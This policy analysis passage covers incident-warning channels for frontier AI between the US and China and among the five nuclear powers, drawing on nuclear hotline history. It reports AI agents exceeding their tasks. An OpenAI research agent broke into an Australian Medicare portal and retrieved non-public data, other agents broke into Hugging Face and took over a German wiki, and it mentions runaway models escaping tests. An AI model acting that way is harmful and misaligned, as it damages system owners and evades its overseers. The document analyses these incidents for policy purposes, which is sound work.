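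It is unclear how much the presidents agreed on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The guardrails may consist only of the understanding on human involvement in military operations that Bessent described the next day. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how that understanding would work.

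The two governments do not appear to have held the dialogue since September. As of 17 November they had not announced a date, and by early December no report had appeared of a meeting separate from the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen. They may have met quietly, or decided that the conversation counted as the November exchange. If neither is true, they missed the only deadline in their agreement. Trump and Xi have another opportunity in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

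Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen also show how narrow the cooperation is. AsiaOne reported that he told CNBC American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a fault in one of those models would have to consider how Washington might use the admission.

### What a channel has to settle

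For an incident channel to work, the two governments have to agree on when to use it, who answers and what follows, which is harder than setting up a telephone number. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements left out most of these details, and nothing that emerged from Shenzhen filled the gaps.

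| Matter to settle | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | "Serious incidents" involving a country's models, according to Bessent | A definition, a scale of severity, or whether near misses count |
| Who sends and receives it | The two governments | The offices, their staffing and their access to leaders |
| How fast | "Promptly", according to Bessent | A deadline, or a duty to confirm receipt |
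| What the sender must disclose | Nothing | The minimum contents of a message and what the sender may withhold |
| What happens next | Nothing | Further reports, help, or a pause before retaliation |

**The trigger.** Bessent's description fits a case in which an American company's model breaks into a Chinese power station, since Washington would be reporting on an American model. It fits less well if a Chinese company publishes a model that anyone can download, and criminals in another country modify it and attack American hospitals. The Chinese government might then know less about the attack than the hospitals do. If the threshold for alerts is too low, officials will learn to ignore them, and if it is too high, the warning may come when the other side is already preparing its response. Two grades of message would help, one for routine notices and one for emergencies.

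The officials who negotiated the channel work on trade and are unlikely to be the right people to read a computer log in an emergency. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI. The United States divides the work among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. Each side therefore has to name an office to send and receive messages, and the two offices need similar powers.

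Both governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. OpenAI said that in the Australian case of June 2026, its model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. Australia's prime minister did not speak about it until late September. A fast channel between the US and China is of little use if a company takes weeks to report an incident to its own government, so the channel needs domestic rules that require companies to report promptly.

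An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report from 17 September. There is little reason to expect an answer on the existing military hotline in that time. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

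The governments could reduce the delay by separating technical messages from political ones. Duty officers would have standing permission to confirm that they had received an alert and to pass on facts from an agreed list. Political leaders could take longer to decide what to say about blame.

The recipient of an alert cannot be sure that it is honest, because a government could order an attack and then use the channel to call it an accident. An alert is more useful if it contains something the recipient can check or act on without trusting the sender. For instance, the sender could list the network addresses the runaway system was operating from, so that defenders could block them. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hold back even that.

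Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical event for an attack. An alert could even increase the danger if the recipient read it as a confession. The governments could agree in advance that the sender will give updates at fixed intervals and say what it is doing to stop the system, while the recipient holds off retaliating for a stated period. No government would promise to wait while an attack disabled its defences, but a short pause for lesser harm seems possible.

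### Nuclear-style safeguards

The experts in the Reuters report belong to a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Track 2 dialogues are talks among non-government experts that often inform official ones. Two participants published proposals in September, shortly before the summit.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worried that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim could not tell whether the rival government had ordered the attack. The rule would be easier to accept because both governments could still attack each other's networks on human orders. If both kept to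 it, any attack a machine started by itself would be unintended, and the government responsible could say so without giving up a policy it wanted to defend. But the victim could not check whether a human had given the order.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai went further and proposed red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, two countries could use the same words to justify very different degrees of machine autonomy, as they can under the Shenzhen understanding.

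Jiang's remaining proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that automated systems on both sides might react to each other. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The option to say it is still investigating is the most useful, because a government will often not know what happened within the first hour.

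Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Two weeks later, the two governments agreed on a channel that covers part of what Jiang wanted. He had asked for a line between the militaries, but trade officials negotiated the one they announced.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking regularly before the first AI crisis. The unanswered calls of 2023 support this argument, since the line existed and Chinese officials chose not to use it. Regular traffic, such as test messages and notices of minor faults, would show whether the equipment and the staff worked. It would also make an unanswered call look deliberate, because an office that had answered every week for a year could not easily pretend to have missed it.

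A habit of talking among duty officers would solve only part of the problem. According to Freeman, Chinese officers stayed silent because they had no authority to speak, and knowing their American counterparts better would not give it to them. The leaders would have to grant that authority in advance, so the officers could form the habit only if Xi decided to allow it.

### Two powers or five

A two-power channel is quicker to agree on. The US and Chinese presidents first agreed to hold talks in May and announced the channel in September, while the five leaders' statement on nuclear war took at least two years by the Chinese account. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Washington and Beijing have postponed the hardest parts, but only two governments rather than five would have to agree on those.

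A two-power channel also suits the technology better than a five-power one. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so their governments would send most of the alerts and are the ones that could order a developer to stop. Britain, France and Russia would mostly receive warnings. Including them would give three more governments a say in what counts as an incident, and the American government is more likely to describe a fault in a commercial model to China alone than to both China and Russia.

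The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on a single relationship, the one between Trump and Xi, which Bessent himself said now defines relations between the countries. The AI talks also began inside trade consultations, and the presidents have put off deciding the future of their tariff truce until the Miami meeting. If the truce collapsed, Beijing might suspend the AI dialogue along with the other talks.

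China's conduct in 2024 suggests that a five-power forum would survive disagreements between Washington and Beijing better than a bilateral channel would. Beijing suspended its arms control consultations with the United States that year, but it still chaired the P5 process and convened the Dubai meeting on doctrine. A government can attend a meeting of five without appearing to reward a member it is in dispute with. But the P5 process is a forum for occasional consultation, and nobody has tested whether five governments would keep answering an emergency line during a similar dispute.

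Excluding the other three powers would matter most when they are the victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, and the June intrusion was in Australia. Washington would have had no reason to report either case to Beijing, and a US-China channel would not have helped Paris or Canberra. France and Britain are American allies and can probably get information in other ways. Russia's exclusion is more serious because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, its relations with Washington are poor, and it could easily mistake an intrusion by a runaway American model for preparation for war.

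The nuclear powers dealt with a similar problem in pairs. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. France made an arrangement with Moscow on accidents in 1976, and Britain did the same in 1977. The treaties that limited American and Soviet or Russian strategic weapons, up to New START, were also bilateral, while the P5 process has produced no binding measures.

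The 1971 agreement is the closest nuclear model for the US-China channel, and it specified more exactly when a government had to send a warning. This was easier to specify because a possible nuclear detonation is much simpler to describe than a serious AI incident. The French and British agreements show how a two-power arrangement can spread without a five-power negotiation. But covering every pair among the five would take ten such arrangements, and if each pair wrote its own definition of an incident, the same event could require a warning to one capital and not to another.

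## Whether a five-power channel could handle catastrophic AI risk

One channel for all five governments would replace those ten arrangements with a single definition of an incident and a single set of contacts. No government or research institute appears to have publicly proposed such a channel for frontier AI, although several have proposed something similar.

### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal is a framework that the Future of Life Institute published in February 2025. Under it, the five would set up a quick way to communicate when an AI system in nuclear command malfunctions, and an agency to recommend standards and tests. If governments objected, the agency could start with only joint training. The framework covers only nuclear command, but the institute hoped it would grow into a global arrangement that also dealt with terrorists' misuse of AI. The institute said the official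 P5 process was not then discussing AI and nuclear weapons. If so, the five had not yet taken up even the AI question that best fits their mandate.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, advised diplomats to hesitate before adding AI to the agenda of NPT meetings. It preferred a new forum with narrow topics, because vague talk about AI's revolutionary effects could create hype and encourage an arms race. The warning applies even more to frontier AI, since "catastrophic risk" could cover very different events until the members list the ones they mean.

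Other proposals involve different participants. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to set red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reported that France held talks in November with around 50 participants, including heads of government, leaders of the major laboratories and researchers. The talks produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and called for quick results on incident reporting.

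The Center on International Cooperation saw AI diplomacy happening at three scales that autumn: coalitions of like-minded states, the deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes. A five-power forum fits none of these. Researchers who draw on nuclear history have also mostly looked to other institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites several studies of what AI policy could learn from the IAEA, but the P5 process, which has no inspectors, seems to have attracted little interest as a model.

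### The case for a forum of the five

A new forum usually begins with an argument over whom to invite and who will chair it. The five settled both questions years ago, and their officials already meet. They might not need to change the agenda to discuss AI. According to Arms Control Today, France wants the five to start talks on strategic stability during its year as chair, in the hope that these will eventually lead to "a new security framework". Fu Cong raised AI under the same heading in 2022. The existing meetings are a limited basis for AI talks, though, because they are infrequent and the people who attend specialize in nuclear weapons.

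The forum would also bring together all five governments that can veto a Security Council resolution. Any one of them could block the Council from acting in an international crisis caused by an AI system. In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation found that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and struggles to establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. Officials of the five could work on both problems before a crisis, for example by agreeing on what evidence they would want to see. But UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, as the Stimson Center observes. Many would resent a private meeting that appeared to settle the Council's decisions in advance.

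Privacy should make it easier to admit a fault, and Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that smaller gatherings can build support for solutions that larger ones adopt later. But closed talks among the five do not stay private, and a government that expects its offers to appear in the American press will make fewer of them. On 24 September 2026, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had been holding quiet talks with China about its arsenal and an alleged nuclear test. CNN then reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, and senior Chinese officials denied the proposal to Arms Control Today three days later.

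The strongest point in the forum's favor is that it continued during the war in Ukraine. It kept Russian and Western nuclear officials in contact when little else did, and China took part while refusing bilateral arms control consultations with the United States. Neither the US-China channel nor the Western coalitions include Russia.

### Nuclear weapons and frontier AI as subjects for closed talks

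Delegates to the P5 process discuss weapons that their own governments built and guard. Outside China, private companies make the most important decisions about frontier AI, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), and regulators rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them examine. An American delegate can describe her country's nuclear posture from government files, but might have to ask a company about its newest model, and the company could decline to answer. Chinese officials have more direct power over their laboratories, many of which the state directs. The Chinese government might therefore be able to make commitments about a model that the US government could only ask a company to honor.

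Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks such obstacles are real but often overstated. Writing about AI in nuclear forces, it notes that commercial technology comes with standards and testing practices that are already partly public. Negotiators can refer to these more easily than to a classified programme. This would help the five states write an agreement on testing, but it would help much less during an incident, when the company may have the only records of what its model did.

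Warheads are also easier to track than models. They require rare materials and large facilities, and a state that wants to prove how many it has can let inspectors count them. A model is a set of files, and a copy works as well as the original. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) partly answers this problem by noting that companies train the largest models in huge, expensive and visible facilities. Governments could monitor those facilities, as long as progress keeps depending on more computing power, as the paper assumes. But this would cover only the training of models, and a stolen copy can run on much less equipment.

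*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The political obstacles look harder than the technical ones. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights. That would be a serious problem for a treaty, but less so for a consultative channel like the P5 process, which has never verified anything.

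Copying would also make it harder for a government to use the channel to confirm that an emergency was over. A government could report that it had recovered a lost warhead, but if its model had escaped, it could report only that it had shut down every copy it had found, and others might still be running.

The clearest mismatch is the pace of change. In the four and a half months between the end of the 2026 Review Conference and the October consultation, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and Hugging Face. Perry World House replies that what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough for an agreement made now to remain relevant for years. That is persuasive for command systems, which armed forces take a long time to buy and test, but it does not apply to a laboratory accident. The agent that broke into the Australian portal was internal to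 OpenAI, so no organisation had to adopt it before it did harm.

The five could at least keep their agreements from going out of date unnoticed. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends that states repeat their fail-safe reviews of nuclear command as AI changes. A list of reportable AI incidents could carry an expiry date for the same reason, so officials would have to revise it or openly let it lapse.

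Deterrence is the one difference that makes a five-power channel more promising for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons work by threat, so the five gain something from keeping their rivals uncertain, but they gain nothing similar from uncertainty about a runaway model. If such a model attacked other countries, the government of the country where it originated would want others to believe that it did not order the attack, and the victims would want facts that could help them stop it, so a single message could serve both sides.

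This common interest covers accidents and terrorism but not states' deliberate use of AI. The skills that let an agent escape from a test are also useful to an intelligence service, and no delegation will explain how its own service uses them. Fear of retaliation also gives a government a strong reason to control its nuclear weapons, but it does not restrain a model and only indirectly restrains the company that trains it. The Future of Life Institute adds that a state investing heavily in AI may deny the risks to keep public support. Its warning concerned nuclear command, but the temptation is at least as great with commercial AI, in which far more voters and investors have a stake.

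### The membership problem

The five nuclear-weapon states are a poor match for the countries that lead in AI. Chatham House puts the United States and China far ahead of other countries, with reported private investment of about $110 billion in the United States in 2024 and a projected $98 billion of investment in China in 2025. Britain and France have valuable expertise, but Russia would be included mainly because of its nuclear weapons and its veto. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* finds some irony in the Security Council debating AI while its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Türk's criterion would produce a more sensible list, but it would raise the problem of Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips and which Beijing would refuse to sit with as a state. An advantage of using the existing five is that nobody has to negotiate their membership.

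The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that an arrangement that excludes much of the world will lack verification and legitimacy. A forum of the five would be better at verification than a club of democracies, because both leading AI powers would belong to it, but it would have less legitimacy, because its members owe their places to a nuclear test or a wartime alliance. It would also miss risks from countries outside it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) warns that weak regulation in a single country can endanger everyone. A company could run a dangerous model from a data centre in a country that the forum's rules don't cover.

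### The Medicare breach of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November show who knew about it and when. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
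|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of "billions" of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
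| 15 September | The agency confirms that its server has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses it in New York | 96 |

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in. It evidently did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Albanese later complained to Sam Altman about OpenAI's slow disclosure, and that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

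A channel between governments could not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach and no government had anything to report. The company then took another 29 days to write to Australia. A five-power forum could have helped only during those 29 days, and only if several people had acted first.

OpenAI would have had to tell a US agency, and officials there would have had to decide whether the breach was serious enough to report. They might well have decided it was not, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the agent had left only a small test file on the server. If they had considered it serious enough, and the forum had kept the P5 process's timetable, they would have raised it at the next meeting. The next known consultation of the five was in the week of 5 October, almost two weeks after Albanese told the press.

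Even then, nobody at the meeting would have had a duty to tell Australia. British officials might have wanted to, since the two countries are close allies, but doing so would have broken the forum's confidentiality.

A faster forum could have been worse for Australia. OpenAI's email explained that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. If Washington had passed this on to the other four powers in mid-August, Russian and Chinese officials would have known about a flaw in an Australian government server almost a month before the people who could fix it. OpenAI or Washington should have sent the warning straight to an office in Canberra that was staffed at night.

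The forum would be more useful if the agent had broken into a Russian power company. Moscow might suspect an American attack, and the US-China channel would not help. A line among the five governments would let Washington explain, and Chinese officials could question the explanation too. But the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres are still in contact, and the two governments could extend the centres' work to AI faster than five governments could agree on a new system.

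The Medicare case was not the only one that the developer discovered late. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. In these cases, the government of the developer's country would have had no warning to send, or only one it had learned from someone other than the developer.

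### Which causes of the nuclear stall would return

The five would be almost as unwilling to accept limits on AI development as they have been to accept obligations on nuclear weapons. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home. A duty to warn should be easier to accept, because any of the five could be the next victim. But in the nuclear forum, China and Russia dismissed cooperation on accidents, saying their own weapons were safe. After the summer of 2026, no government can credibly call AI accidents far-fetched, but China and Russia could still treat them as an American problem.

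Hostility would probably damage an AI channel more than it has damaged the nuclear talks. The American accusation against China over testing concerns an event at a remote site in 2020, while an accusation over AI might come from a government whose hospitals or power stations were under attack at that moment. The testing dispute also casts doubt on American restraint. In the week of the October consultation, the US mission to the UN said the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against nuclear testing, according to Arms Control Today. The low rank of the delegates has weakened the nuclear forum since 2022, but rank would matter less for technical warnings, which duty officers can exchange without implying that relations have returned to normal.

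Weak design is the easiest fault for the five to avoid. They could start with a small staff, written records and fixed dates, but they would still have to agree on these by consensus. Russia could object to the dates, and an American delegation that took Kratsios's speech literally could treat even a three-person secretariat as the start of global governance.

Inequality among the five would be a bigger obstacle than it is in nuclear talks, and it would take a different form. In nuclear talks, China argues that it is too far behind the United States and Russia to accept limits. In AI talks, the United States and China would have most of the information, and the other three would mostly be asking for it. Washington would want something in return. Britain could offer its experience in testing models, and France could offer its contacts with companies such as Hugging Face. Russia's best offer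 would be a promise to ask for an explanation before treating an AI intrusion as an attack. That promise might be worth more to Washington than anything technical that Britain or France could provide.

No treaty has ever limited frontier AI, so an AI forum would begin without one, just as the P5 Process now operates without New START. Russian and American officials could once show the other three how their inspections worked, but no two governments have comparable experience with AI. If the US-China channel handles a few real incidents, and both governments are willing to describe how they did it, the other three could learn from that experience.

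The five would also lack outside deadlines. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. But none of the states that spoke can require the five to report on AI by a particular date, as the NPT's members did for nuclear weapons in 2010.

### Design changes and their drawbacks

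The cheapest improvement would be a fixed contact point in each capital. This office would answer at any hour and have the authority to call both the national leadership and the AI companies. It could prevent delays like the one in Australia, where OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public and almost 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with it.

The drawback is that the best-qualified office often belongs to an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and other governments might make similar choices. A government that reported a weakness to such an office would be giving it to an agency that also exploits weaknesses. A civilian office would be less threatening, but it would probably have fewer experts and less access to secret information. The five could limit first messages to what a defender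 needs to block an attack, which would reduce, but not remove, the risk that the recipient exploits the weakness.

Adding technical staff would fill the most obvious gap in the nuclear delegations. The non-government experts convened by GCSP in 2024 insisted that talks on AI in nuclear systems would have substance only if the five sent the right people. For frontier AI, these would be people from the government institutes that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Scientists may also trust one another's results more easily. Chatham House credits scientist-led venues with a strong "depoliticizing effect".

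But the institutes are neither equally strong nor fully informed. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that each of the five set up a safety institute. Britain committed £100 million to its institute over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) urged the US government to strengthen CAISI as the main federal body for frontier AI safety, which suggests that CAISI was not yet strong enough for that role.

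Western governments would also hesitate to let their testers work with Russians. The questions that reveal whether a model can help make a pathogen are dangerous, and only a few countries are exploring joint tests of this kind, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The testers could still usefully discuss how they decide an incident is over, or which records they ask a company to keep, because the answers would not help anyone build a weapon.

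Company reporting duties would have sped up the Medicare warning the most. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, and to report material changes within four business days. Had the same deadline applied to incidents, OpenAI would have had to notify the US government by 18 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia.

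Companies will resist such a duty, especially if they think their reports could reach Beijing or Moscow. A law could let the government forward only the facts that a victim needed, but companies would have to trust officials to respect that limit in an emergency. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records. A useful law would therefore require companies to do such searches regularly and set a maximum interval between them. That would be expensive for a company with billions of runs to check, although OpenAI has shown that it is possible.

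Each government could impose reporting duties on its own companies now, without a five-power forum, and the duties would be just as useful for warning a country outside the five, such as Australia. Without these duties, a five-power channel would mostly carry news that governments had already read elsewhere.

Briefings for excluded states would answer part of the complaint that non-nuclear-weapon states make about the P5 process. For AI, a general briefing around a meeting, like those the five began giving in 2015, would be too late for a country whose systems were already under attack. Members would have to tell that country before they told each other, whether or not it belonged to the forum.

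The United States might accept this rule for Australia and reject it for Iran. A government could reasonably fear that a hostile victim would use the technical details to attack someone else with the same weakness. But if the five allowed exceptions for hostile states, the rule would fail in the cases where a misunderstanding was most likely to lead to war. They might compromise by always telling the victim that the attack was happening and that no government had ordered it, while withholding the attack method until others had repaired their systems.

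Even extensive briefings would not give other states a say in the rules. They would learn what the five had decided to count as an incident, but they could not change the definition, and they might suspect that the five had written it to suit their own intelligence services. Inviting more states to write the rules would address this, but the talks would lose the small size and privacy that were the reasons for choosing the five.
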